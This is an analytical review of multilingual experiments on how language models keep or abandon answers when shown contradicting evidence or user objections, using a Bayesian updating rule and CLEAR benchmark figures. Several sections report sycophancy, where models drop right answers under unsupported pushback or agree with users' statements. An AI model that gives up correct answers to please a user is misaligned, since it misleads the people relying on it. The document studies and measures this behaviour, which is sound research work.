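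A reasoning chain can also fail to support the answer that follows it. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, removed the final answers from about 66,000 chains in six languages and translated the non-English chains into English. They then had another model choose the answer the remaining reasoning supported. For chains from Qwen3-32B, the other model's choice differed from Qwen3-32B's own answer, or was inconclusive, in 2.2% of English cases and 9.8% of Korean ones.

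Such a mismatch is a useful warning, but most wrong answers don't have one. Combined, the published rates for Qwen3-32B in Korean imply that about 41% of the answers with a mismatch were wrong, compared with 22% of all answers. Only 19% of the wrong answers had a mismatch. For the other 81%, the reasoning appeared to support the answer.

The exact rates are uncertain because the judging model's answer matched that of human reviewers in only 15 of 24 test cases (62.5%), and translation may have introduced some of the mismatches outside English.

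A model's confidence in its reasoning chain can differ from its confidence in the answer. In experiments by Resck and colleagues, the probability of the final answer fell in languages with less text, while token probabilities over the whole chain barely changed. This fits the earlier MGSM results, in which average token margins stayed flat as accuracy fell sharply.

In Yoruba, the final answer's probability averaged 93%, far above the accuracy, so it is not a safe substitute. This is another reason to rely on agreement among complete chains, or on the model's assessment of its finished answer, for multi-step problems.

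## How to tell justified resistance to evidence from overconfidence

A model is justified in keeping an answer that a source contradicts if the answer is more likely to be correct than the source. To apply this standard, researchers need to know how often the model and the source are each correct. The stubborn rate, the share of correct closed-book answers that a model keeps when shown false evidence, doesn't measure either of these.

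### The updating rule

For a yes/no question, let *p* be the probability that the model's closed-book answer is right, and let *r* be the reliability of a source that contradicts it, meaning the share of such questions the source gets right.

Before the model sees the source, the odds that its answer is right are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the answer is right, the source can contradict it only by being wrong, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. If the answer is wrong, the source contradicts it by being right, which has a probability of *r*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

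updated odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

The model should keep its answer if the updated odds are above 1. That requires *p*(1 − *r*) to be greater than *r*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

*p* > *r*.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, scored models by the rule that a source with a reliability of 50% should never change an answer to a yes/no question, because it is no better than a coin toss.

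Suppose a model answers with 0.8 confidence and a source with 0.7 reliability contradicts it. If the confidence is accurate, the updated odds that the answer is right are 0.8/0.2 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71. The answer still has a 63% chance of being right, so the model should keep it.

If the answers this model gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right only 55% of the time, the updated odds are 0.55/0.45 × 0.3/0.7 = 0.52. Its answer then has a 34% chance of being right, so the model should switch. The table shows the same calculation as counts for 1,000 questions.

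| | Right 80% of the time | Right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the source contradicts | 240 | 165 |
| Wrong answers that the source contradicts | 140 | 315 |
| Chance that a contradicted answer is right | 63% | 34% |
| Better choice | Keep | Switch |

In both columns, the model reports the same confidence, receives the same source and may well keep the same answer. Keeping it is robust in the first column and overconfident in the second, and we can distinguish them only by measuring how accurate the model's answers are at that confidence level.

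The calculation assumes that the model and the source make mistakes independently. If both learned from the same mistaken websites, the 63% and 34% would change, but keeping the model's answer would still be better whenever the model is right more often than the source. The number of right answers that the source contradicts is the model's total right answers minus those on which both are right. The number of wrong answers that it contradicts is the source's total right answers minus the same overlap, so the size of the overlap doesn't affect which number is larger.

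Questions with more options need one more number. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, describe a source that is right with probability *r* on four-option questions and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If *q* is the probability that the option it names is right, the model should keep its own answer when

*p* × (1 − *r*)/3 > *q* × *r*.

With *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, the left side is 0.08. If the other three options share the remaining 20% equally, the right side is 0.047 and the model should keep its answer. If the source names an option that holds all of the 20%, the right side is 0.14 and the model should switch. Yes/no questions are simpler to interpret because the only other option always holds all of the remaining probability.

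### Starting confidence and the response to evidence

The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, turns the multiplication into a subtraction:

updated log-odds = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − log(*r*/(1 − *r*)).

A model can resist evidence because it starts with high confidence or because the evidence barely changes its confidence. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured these two factors separately in 56 models under 13 kinds of social pressure. An answer changed only when the push towards the wrong option was larger than the model's initial preference for the right one. Calibration concerns the starting confidence, and even a well-calibrated model can respond too much or too little to evidence.

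In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, adjusted its confidence to match its accuracy, and then showed it advice from another model whose accuracy was stated. The prompt for the final choice either displayed Gemma's first answer or hid it. When the advice opposed that answer, Gemma switched 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden.

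The questions and the model's knowledge were the same, so the visible answer alone accounts for most of the resistance. With the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. The same model's confidence changed too little or too much depending on whether the prompt showed the earlier answer. CLEAR's prompts contain only the question and the evidence, so a visible earlier answer can't explain the resistance in those tests.

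Models may also give too little weight to how reliable a source is. On four-option questions, a source that is right 25% of the time provides no information. Yet Guo and colleagues found that two models with about 2 billion parameters moved towards such a source's answer, and did so even when the prompt gave its accuracy as zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the suggested answer, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 and 0.40 in Gemma 4.

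*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Claude and a Gemma model responded more clearly to stated reliability than Qwen, which followed misleading sources at similar rates whether the prompt described them as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. So a model's low resistance in a language is weak evidence of low confidence, because it may be following whatever the prompt suggests.

### Better knowledge or inflated confidence?

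Zhao and colleagues found that models answering true/false questions that take several steps resisted false evidence more in English and German than in Turkish and Bengali. Better knowledge could explain this. Before seeing any evidence, the six models averaged 68% accuracy in English and between 54% and 63% in the other nine languages. Every model was most accurate in English.

If a source is 60% reliable, a model that is right 68% of the time should keep its answers, while one that is right 55% of the time should switch. A perfectly calibrated model that followed the updating rule would therefore keep its answers more often in English, so the difference can arise without overconfidence.

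Higher accuracy doesn't always come with more resistance, however. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked three models the same questions in six languages and then objected to their answers without giving a reason. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 was right 70% of the time in English and 60% in Japanese, but it abandoned 64% of its right answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate and more resistant than Qwen. An unsupported objection is much weaker evidence than a document, but the Qwen result shows that a model can resist least in the language in which it is most accurate.

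Inflated confidence could come from instruction tuning, which uses mostly high-resource languages and can raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. If these effects are strongest in the languages with the most tuning examples, a model might keep its English answers more often than its accuracy justifies. The stubborn rate cannot measure this because it excludes answers that were initially wrong.

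Most models in the earlier comparisons were better calibrated on average in English, which is evidence against this explanation. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that overconfidence was greatest on difficult tests and that models were underconfident on easy ones. The same question is usually easier for a model in English, so this pattern implies more overconfidence in low-resource languages.

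But an average also includes answers that the model would readily give up. The answers it keeps when contradicted are probably those it is most confident in, and it can be overconfident about these even if its average confidence is accurate. Zhao and colleagues did not record confidence, so the CLEAR results can't settle the question.

### Other explanations

#### Lucky guesses

A model that guesses on true/false questions is right half the time. These lucky guesses count as right closed-book answers, but the model has no basis for keeping them when it is shown contrary evidence. The stubborn rate can therefore be low in a language with many lucky guesses, even if the model keeps answers based on knowledge as often as it does in English.

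A simple correction estimates how much the model knows. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which rearranges to

known share = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The table applies this to the average closed-book accuracy of the six models in CLEAR. The last column divides the known share by accuracy.

| Language | Accuracy | Known share | Right answers that were known |
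|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| German | 62% | 24% | 38% |
| Turkish | 59% | 17% | 29% |
| Swahili | 56% | 11% | 21% |
| Icelandic | 54% | 9% | 16% |

The models' accuracy is 12 points higher in English than in Swahili, but the share of right answers that they knew rather than guessed is 32 points higher. Suppose that the models keep 50% of known answers and 10% of lucky guesses in both languages. The stubborn rate would then be 31% in English and 18% in Swahili, even though the models are equally likely to keep an answer they know in either language.

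The correction is rough. It assumes that the model has either learned an answer or has no information about it, when the model may lean towards one answer. It also assumes that guesses are right half the time, but if 60% of the correct answers are "false", a model that always answers "false" gets 60% right without having learned any of them. If the model has learned some wrong answers, its accuracy falls and the correction understates how many right answers it has learned.

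Asking a model the same question several times doesn't necessarily show whether it is guessing. CLEAR takes the most common of three answers, but it uses a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so a guess can look like stable knowledge. De Marez and colleagues also asked each question 20 times in open-ended form and dropped the questions the model never got right. For the typical remaining question, the model was right 19 times out of 20.

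A true/false question has no such open form, but researchers can also ask it in reversed wording. A model that knows the answer should say "true" to one version and "false" to the other. Asking both versions also shows whether the model tends to favour one word. Huang and Zhang (2026) found in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that objections from a user moved models towards answering "no", however the question was phrased. Such a habit would look like persuasion when the model first answered "yes" and like resistance when it first answered "no".

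#### Evidence that the model misunderstands or doubts

A model may keep its answer because it didn't understand the evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave models correct evidence about claims in four languages. Llama 3.1 8B judged 80% of the claims correctly in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Nearly all the claims were false, so these figures mostly reflect how often the model chose "refuted", and the drop could come from poor comprehension or from a tendency to choose another label. Still, a drop this large makes it unsafe to assume that a model understands evidence equally well in every language.

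In CLEAR, LLaMA-3.1-8B had both its highest stubborn rate and its lowest persuasion rate in Icelandic, where its closed-book accuracy was no better than guessing. Poor comprehension could explain this odd result, because it would make a model keep right and wrong answers alike.

A model may also understand the evidence and have good reason to doubt it. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, gave models false evidence on English questions that require several facts. When the passage contained every link between the question and the false answer, it misled GPT-4 on 86.5% of the questions in one dataset. Removing a key piece of the passage lowered that figure to 52.2%. For Llama 2, the same change lowered it only from 78.2% to 76.9%.

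A translation that breaks one of these links could make the evidence less convincing in that language, and the model would look more robust there even if it had no more knowledge. The wording of the evidence matters especially for CLEAR, because language models wrote the passages for its multi-step questions. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models revise their beliefs under pressure from users, warns that some of its generated evidence may not support the intended answer.

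A model's resistance to implausible evidence is easily mistaken for robust knowledge. If the false passages are unconvincing and the true ones are sound, a model can keep its right answers and correct its wrong ones based on the quality of the passages alone. Researchers can check this by asking people who haven't seen the answers to rate how convincing each passage is in each language.

#### Instructions and unusable replies

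CLEAR prompts models to answer "based on the provided Context". A model that follows this instruction should change its answer whenever the passage contradicts it, even if the model has good reason to think the passage is wrong. Its low stubborn rate would then measure instruction-following, and differences between languages could reflect how well it follows instructions in each.

Unusable replies, meaning those that are neither true nor false, lower both of CLEAR's rates. The stubborn rate counts a right answer as kept only if the model gives it again, and the persuasion rate counts a wrong answer as corrected only if the model then gives the right one. A model that gives many unusable replies in a language could therefore seem both easy to mislead and hard to correct in that language.

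### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern to expect in a language where one explanation dominates, and the check that would best identify it.

| Explanation | Right answers, false evidence | Wrong answers, true evidence | Identifying check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | Mostly kept | Mostly corrected | Confidence matches accuracy, and the model switches when the source is more reliable than its answers |
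| Inflated confidence | Mostly kept | Often kept | Confidence is above accuracy, and the model resists sources that are more reliable than its answers |
| Lucky guesses | Often dropped | Mostly corrected | Resistance rises when researchers exclude inconsistent answers |
| Misunderstood evidence | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | The model fails simple questions about the passage |
| Obedience to the prompt | Mostly dropped | Mostly corrected | A neutral prompt changes the result, while the source's reliability hardly does |
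| Implausible false evidence | Mostly kept | Mostly corrected | Resistance falls when the false passages are more convincing |
| Unusable replies | Low recorded rate of keeping | Low recorded rate of correction | Many replies are neither true nor false |

Better knowledge and implausible evidence predict the same behaviour, while lucky guesses and obedience predict somewhat similar behaviour. Inflated confidence and misunderstood evidence also look alike if the model keeps most of its wrong answers. Stubborn and persuasion rates can therefore rule out some explanations but can't distinguish all of them. Several explanations may also apply at once. For example, a model may have both better knowledge and inflated confidence in English.

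### An experiment that could decide

#### Record right and wrong answers

Pokharel and Agrawal sort each result by whether the first answer was right and whether the model kept it. This separates a model that gives up right answers from one that was wrong from the start. They call a wrong answer that the model keeps under pressure "honest uncertainty", but they did not measure confidence, so that category could include overconfident mistakes.

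A test of resistance to evidence needs both cases where the model should accept the evidence and cases where it should reject it. Yang and Yeung trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with increasing emphasis on accepting corrections. As the emphasis increased, the model went from accepting a reliable source in 0% of cases to 97%, but from rejecting a source no better than a coin toss in 85% of cases to 0%. A test with only false evidence would have ranked the model that never updated as the most robust.

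Some answers change without any evidence, so the experiment also needs a control. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation with the user's objection deleted and subtracted the changes that still occurred. On some arithmetic problems, up to 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed even without the objection, and these changes would otherwise have counted as giving in. The same control works for documents if researchers replace the evidence with a neutral passage.

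#### Measure confidence before and after

A model's confidence before it sees the evidence is justified if it matches the model's accuracy at that confidence level. The change in confidence afterwards shows how much the evidence moved the model. Both confidence figures should refer to the original answer, even if the model switches to another. If confidence in that answer falls from 80% to 63% after a 70% reliable source contradicts it, the model has updated by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

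A model's final answer alone is not enough to tell justified resistance from overconfidence. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a changed answer doesn't establish a changed belief, because the model may have changed only what it reports. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring the model's confidence after it sees the evidence in a separate prompt that doesn't ask it to please or correct anyone.

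Equal starting confidence also doesn't guarantee an equal response to new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as totals. They selected cases in which both versions led to the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the earlier tosses came as totals, and in another model it moved 2.5 times as far when they came as a list. Three models that first wrote out their reasoning treated both versions nearly alike. Researchers should therefore present the evidence in the same format in every language and test models both with reasoning, which CLEAR switched off, and without it.

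#### Give each source a known reliability

Researchers should decide what each source claims before they see the model's answer. To create a source that is 70% reliable, they can give it the right answer on a random 70% of the questions and a wrong answer on the rest. Some of its claims will then agree with the model's answers, and the updating rule will apply to the claims that contradict them.

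If the evidence is instead chosen to oppose every answer, it is false whenever the model is right and true whenever it is wrong. If the model is right on 68% of questions in English and 56% in Swahili, the evidence is true on 32% in English and 44% in Swahili. The evidence is then less reliable in the language where the model is more accurate, so comparing total switching rates between the languages would be unfair.

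The prompt can state how reliable a source is, but the statement should be true. Kumaran and colleagues invented the adviser in their experiment and set its advice to agree or disagree as each condition required. This design can test whether a model uses the stated figure, but not whether switching makes its answers more accurate. The wording of the statement also affects how well a model uses it. After training, Yang and Yeung's model made the right decision 81% of the time when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage, but only 43% of the time when it gave a count such as three cases out of four.

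*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a complementary test with ordinary documents. It would pair each question with a true correction, a plausible false one and evidence too weak to settle the answer, and mark in advance which source should prevail. Another version would instruct the model to answer from a false document, to distinguish following the instruction from believing the document.

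#### Check comprehension and match the questions

Before asking for a final answer, researchers should test whether the model understood the passage. For the Berlin Wall example, they could ask in a separate prompt which year the document gives for its fall. A model that can't answer this hasn't meaningfully resisted the document.

If researchers dropped the questions whose passages the model didn't understand separately in each language, each language would be left with different questions. It is fairer to compare only the questions whose passages the model understood in every language, and to report how many were excluded. Speakers of each language should check the translations of the evidence and instructions as well as the questions.

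#### Find the point at which the model switches

Researchers can then group answers by confidence and raise the source's reliability in steps from 50% to 95%. Each group's switching point is the reliability at which the model gives up half of the answers in that group. Under the updating rule, it should equal the group's accuracy. The invented figures below show four possible results for answers given with 80% confidence.

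| Accuracy | Switching point | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Justified resistance |
| 55% | 80% | Overconfidence, with a correct response to evidence |
| 80% | 95% | Accurate confidence, but too little response to evidence |
| 80% | 60% | Accurate confidence, but too much response to evidence |

A model with the results in the second row needs better calibrated confidence, while a model with the results in the third or fourth row needs to weigh sources differently. The distinction matters because lowering the confidence of a model that already changes its answers too easily would make it discard even more right answers.

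Real models don't follow the rule closely. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer and a source with a stated accuracy of 60% disagreed with it, the model kept its answer only half the time even at 92% confidence. Before training, Yang and Yeung's Qwen model made the right decision in 64% of cases and had no clear switching point. Training on examples with many combinations of confidence and reliability raised its share of right decisions to 84%. Its switching point then rose with the strength of the first answer, but was about 10 points too high.

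The experiment needs many questions. A confidence group of 250 answers is enough to tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 55%, but not to detect a small difference between two languages. Kumaran and colleagues came closest to this design. They measured confidence before and after the advice and used several levels of stated accuracy, but their prompts were in English.

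## What experiments with contradicting evidence show

CLEAR, the broadest test of how language affects a model's response to contradicting evidence, gives some support to both explanations. English answers that models kept after contradiction were right more often than Swahili ones, which suggests that models know more in English. But one large model also kept more of its wrong answers in English, as an overconfident model would. In experiments with social pressure, altered documents and multi-step problems, models often keep or drop answers for reasons unrelated to their confidence, which makes these results harder to interpret.

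### How CLEAR works

Zhao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate two sets of English questions into Afrikaans, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Icelandic, Japanese, Swahili and Turkish, and people checked the translations. The first set has 898 PopQA questions that ask for the name of a person, place or thing, and the second has 1,000 yes/no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps to answer. A well-known StrategyQA question asks whether Aristotle used a laptop, and answering it requires knowing when he lived and when laptops appeared.

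The six models are GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model faced four tasks:

- It answered from memory.
- It answered again with a document in the same language that contradicted its first answer.
- It answered with a document in a different language from the question.
- It answered with two documents in different languages, one true and one false.

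The second task gives the two rates that the paper compares across languages:

stubborn rate = right answers kept after false evidence ÷ all right closed-book answers

persuasion rate = wrong answers corrected after true evidence ÷ all wrong closed-book answers.

For example, GPT-4o mini answered 741 of the 1,000 StrategyQA questions correctly in English. It kept 39.3% of those answers, or about 291, when a document contradicted them. It corrected 82.2% of its 259 wrong answers, or about 213.

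### Single facts and multi-step questions

The average stubborn rate was 13.4% on PopQA and 28.4% on StrategyQA, while the average persuasion rate was above 80% on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge is harder to override when it is part of a multi-step argument.

The question format could also explain the difference. In PopQA, the false document contains the false name, so the model only has to copy it. In StrategyQA, the model has to work out whether the passage implies "true" or "false". A model that can't do this and guesses will repeat its first answer half the time. If models guessed on 30% of the questions, they would keep 15% of their right answers by chance, which is as large as the difference between the two sets.

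*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models change their answers in conversation, found that evidence corrected a persistent mistake only when it contained the text of the right answer. Copying therefore seems to play a part in these corrections.

A low stubborn rate on facts also doesn't mean that the model lacked the knowledge to resist. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave models false facts in English on questions the models could answer correctly from memory. When answering directly, a Qwen model got only 8% right and Llama 3.1 got 12%. When the models first wrote notes on what they knew about each fact, the figures rose to 67% and 32%.

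### Stubbornness and the amount of text

Zhao and colleagues cite four languages to support their link between stubbornness and training text. On multi-step questions, the average stubborn rate was above 30% in English and German, but 25.1% in Turkish and 25.9% in Bengali.

Other languages don't fit this pattern. The stubborn rate was 30.5% in Icelandic, almost the same as in English (30.7%). It was 29.7% in Afrikaans but only 26.0% in Japanese, which has about 100 times as much text in CulturaX as Afrikaans. Across the nine CLEAR languages in the CulturaX table above, stubborn rate has almost no correlation with resource level (0.06).

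The averages also depend heavily on individual models. Llama kept 47% of its right answers in Icelandic but only 14% to 33% in the other languages. Without Llama, the Icelandic average falls to 27.1% and the correlation with resource level rises to 0.42.

Aya has a similar effect on the comparison between English and Swahili. The other five models were all more stubborn in English, by 1.5 to 17.7 points. Aya was 20.1 points less stubborn in English, so the average difference is only 2.5 points.

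### Do right answers survive more often than wrong ones?

Researchers can test whether a model resists evidence selectively by comparing how often it keeps a right answer after seeing false evidence with how often it keeps a wrong answer after seeing true evidence. On a true/false question, the second rate is 100% minus the persuasion rate, because a model that doesn't correct its answer has normally repeated it.

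The figures below for wrong answers and kept answers were calculated for this report from the StrategyQA results published by Zhao and colleagues, who do not make this comparison. The languages are listed roughly in order of how much text they have.

| Language | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Kept answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.7% | 13.7% | 83% |
| German | 30.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
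| French | 29.9% | 13.5% | 80% |
| Chinese | 28.3% | 14.3% | 77% |
| Japanese | 26.0% | 12.4% | 77% |
| Turkish | 25.1% | 13.2% | 73% |
| Bengali | 25.9% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Icelandic | 30.5% | 17.5% | 66% |
| Afrikaans | 29.7% | 14.3% | 73% |
| Swahili | 28.2% | 18.9% | 64% |

The last column also accounts for closed-book accuracy. In English, the six models gave 4,093 right answers and 1,907 wrong ones. They kept about 1,272 of the right answers and 254 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the kept answers were right. In Swahili, they kept about 940 right answers and 524 wrong ones, so 64% were right.

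These percentages are useful because, under the updating rule, a model should keep an answer that is more likely to be right than the source. Models resisted about equally often in English and Swahili, but their resistance was much better justified in English. If a source is right 70% of the time and models respond to its true and false claims as they did in CLEAR, the answers they keep would be worth keeping on average in English but not in Swahili.

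The accuracy of the kept answers has a correlation of 0.92 with a language's resource level, compared with 0.06 for the stubborn rate. Some of the first correlation reflects higher closed-book accuracy in languages with more text. But the kept answers were also 15 points more accurate than all closed-book answers in English, compared with only 8.5 points in Swahili. Better knowledge in English would produce this difference, since fewer of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

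#### Differences between models

The average for English and Swahili combines very different results.

| Model | English, right kept | English, wrong kept | Swahili, right kept | Swahili, wrong kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.3% | 17.8% | 34.4% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 8.3% | 17.6% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 9.9% | 24.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 13.9% | 26.9% | 19.8% |
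| Qwen3-80B | 51.4% | 26.2% | 33.7% | 17.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 11.8% | 6.4% | 31.9% | 33.5% |

Qwen3-80B's results are the strongest evidence of overconfidence in English. It kept 26.2% of its wrong answers in English and 17.2% in Swahili, a larger difference than chance would usually produce with this many questions. However, it kept right answers about twice as often as wrong ones in both languages. It seems to have been less likely to change its answers in English, whether they were right or wrong. This could be because its confidence was too high or because it gave the documents too little weight. The answers it kept were still right more often in English (82%) than in Swahili (69%), because more of its English answers were right initially.

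When shown a document in Swahili that contradicted its answer, Aya kept 31.9% of its right answers and 33.5% of its wrong ones, so whether it kept an answer did not indicate whether the answer was right. Its closed-book accuracy in Swahili was 49.6%, which is no better than guessing. Aya therefore had no knowledge on which to base its resistance, and it probably kept answers because it failed to understand the document or the task.

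The gap between English and Swahili was much smaller for the two models that were strongest in Swahili. The answers GPT-4o mini kept were right 86% of the time in English and 83% in Swahili. For Gemini, the figures were 86% and 77%. Much of the difference in the averages therefore comes from models that could barely answer the questions in Swahili.

#### How unusable replies could mislead

Unusable replies lower the persuasion rate, so the subtraction above counts some of them as wrong answers that the model kept. The published tables do not include the number of unusable replies in each language.

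Even a small number of unusable replies would affect the comparison. If 7% of the Swahili replies were unusable and all of the English ones were usable, the Swahili figures would need to be recalculated without those replies. Models would then have kept about 30% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones in Swahili, nearly the same as in English. The share of kept answers that were right would rise from 64% to about 74%, still below the English figure of 83%.

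PopQA can't show whether a model held on to its first answer, because the model can replace one wrong name with another. In English, 18.7% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even though the document contained the right name, but some of those may be new mistakes.

#### What CLEAR leaves out

Zhao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and asked for only "true" or "false" as an answer. The results therefore show how models respond to a passage without writing out any reasoning, even though StrategyQA questions take several steps. A written reasoning chain might lead a model to identify a passage as implausible, or it might produce arguments that lead the model to accept it.

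Only the tasks with evidence included the instruction to answer from the supplied document, and such wording can change the result. *Task Matters* (2026) compared tasks that need the model's memory with tasks that need only the supplied text. It found that asking for explanations or repeating material made models rely more on the text, which helped when the text held the answer and hurt when the task required the model's own knowledge.

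The largest gap is that CLEAR didn't record confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) measured it on an English and a Chinese test set. Calibration error rose when none of the ten passages in the prompt supported the right answer. When half the passages supported it, calibration improved on the English set but worsened on the Chinese one. Evidence can therefore change a model's calibration as well as its answer, and the effect may differ between languages.

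### When two documents disagree

In CLEAR's third task, the document and the question were in different languages. Zhao and colleagues found that documents in languages with more text available were better at correcting wrong answers on multi-step questions. Documents in Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans did better than those in Chinese, Japanese and Bengali on questions about names. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which makes names easier to match across languages.

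If script matters, it seems to matter mainly when the question and document are in different languages. When both were in the same language, Chinese and Japanese documents corrected 83.0% and 82.4% of wrong PopQA answers, more than documents in Swahili (77.7%) or Icelandic (79.3%), which use Latin script.

In the fourth task, models received a true document in one language and a false one in another. The table shows average accuracy across the six models, calculated from the published results. It groups cases by whether the model's closed-book answers were right in both languages or wrong in both. This grouping follows the paper's text, but the original table's caption describes the groups differently.

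| Questions | Closed-book answers | Question in the true document's language | Question in the false document's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Right in both | 79% | 56% |
| StrategyQA | Wrong in both | 52% | 24% |
| PopQA | Right in both | 73% | 39% |
| PopQA | Wrong in both | 59% | 17% |

Asking the question in the false document's language lowered scores by 23 to 28 points on StrategyQA and 34 to 43 points on PopQA. On PopQA, the question's language had a larger effect than whether the model could already answer correctly. A bilingual user could therefore get different answers from the same two documents by switching languages.

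This preference doesn't depend on what the model already believes. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on Wikipedia facts too recent for the models to have learned, and dropped every question that a model could answer from memory. Each model saw an article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and an English article altered to contradict it.

On average across the eight models, answers agreed with the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. The effect was just as clear when Ki and colleagues swapped the two accounts, and it appeared in both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and small open models. In the commercial models, it mostly disappeared when the English article lacked the fact instead of contradicting it. These models could read both languages, but they favored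 the article in the question's language when the two articles conflicted.

The three open models also assigned a higher probability to the non-English article's answer when the question was in that article's language, with the largest increase in Bengali and the smallest in French. A high probability after a model reads mixed documents may therefore reflect the language of the question, so it is a poor measure of the model's confidence before reading them.

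### Pressure from a user instead of evidence

The experiment by Pokharel and Agrawal, published in October 2026, used unsupported objections from a user instead of evidence. It included 100 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 100 exam questions from GlobalMMLU. The user told the model that it was incorrect, said that most people disagreed, expressed doubt, or made an emotional appeal, but never named another answer.

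The table shows how often each model abandoned a right answer on TruthfulQA, averaged over the four kinds of objection.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

All six languages have a lot of text, so a shortage of training text can't explain why Qwen's rates differ so much. Training to please users may have affected Qwen's English behaviour most, but the experiment did not test this.

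The other models don't share this pattern. Llama's rates differed by only 7 points between languages. On the exam questions, GPT-5.4 mini gave way most often in Japanese (30%) and least often in Spanish (14%). In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) measured whether models agreed with users' statements and found another pattern. Claude stayed neutral in 328 of 353 English responses and 301 of 353 Chinese ones, while the models agreed more often when prompted in Arabic. The direction of the difference between languages depends on the model and the kind of pressure.

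#### Wrong answers that models keep

Pokharel and Agrawal also recorded what happened to wrong answers. The shares below, for TruthfulQA across all six languages, are the published totals divided by the number of right and wrong first answers.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 36% |

All three models kept right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. An answer was therefore more likely to be right if the model kept it, even though the objections contained no evidence. The published tables don't separate the wrong answers by language, so it is unclear whether Qwen's firmness in Japanese was equally selective or whether Qwen ignored Japanese objections in general.

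Calling these kept mistakes "Honest Uncertainty" is misleading, because there is little reason to expect an uncertain model to keep its answer when someone objects. "Kept error" would describe the category without implying a cause.

When a model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right in roughly 40% to 45% of cases. A user who objects without giving a reason can therefore correct some mistakes, but will also lose some right answers.

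Asking the models to reason briefly in English before answering made them much less likely to abandon right answers. Qwen's average rate on TruthfulQA fell from 35% to 9%. The prompt also made models less likely to change wrong answers. If reasoning has a similar effect with documents, CLEAR's stubborn rates are lower than they would be for models that reason first.

### Altered documents in fact-checking

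*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, from November 2026, tested how tampering with good evidence affects models' fact-checking. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B used fact-checking articles to judge 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The study then damaged the articles by deleting sentences, inserting unrelated ones, or changing details in the sentences closest to the claim.

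Changing details in the evidence, which left it looking relevant but made it false, lowered scores the most. With details changed in 70% of the selected sentences, Llama's score fell from 80% to 17% in English and from 71% to 24% in German. At 40%, its English score was 22% with changed details, compared with 56% when the most relevant sentences were deleted instead.

The German figures show why these scores are a poor measure of accuracy. A score of 70.53% is 134 of 190 claims, but the dataset marks only 109 of the German claims as refuted. The score therefore seems to include claims that the model wrongly called "refuted".

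The study also concludes that losses are larger in languages with fewer resources. When details in the articles were changed, however, scores fell most in English, by 63 points, followed by German, by 46 points. The Greek and Romanian scores were already low with the undamaged articles, so they could not fall much further.

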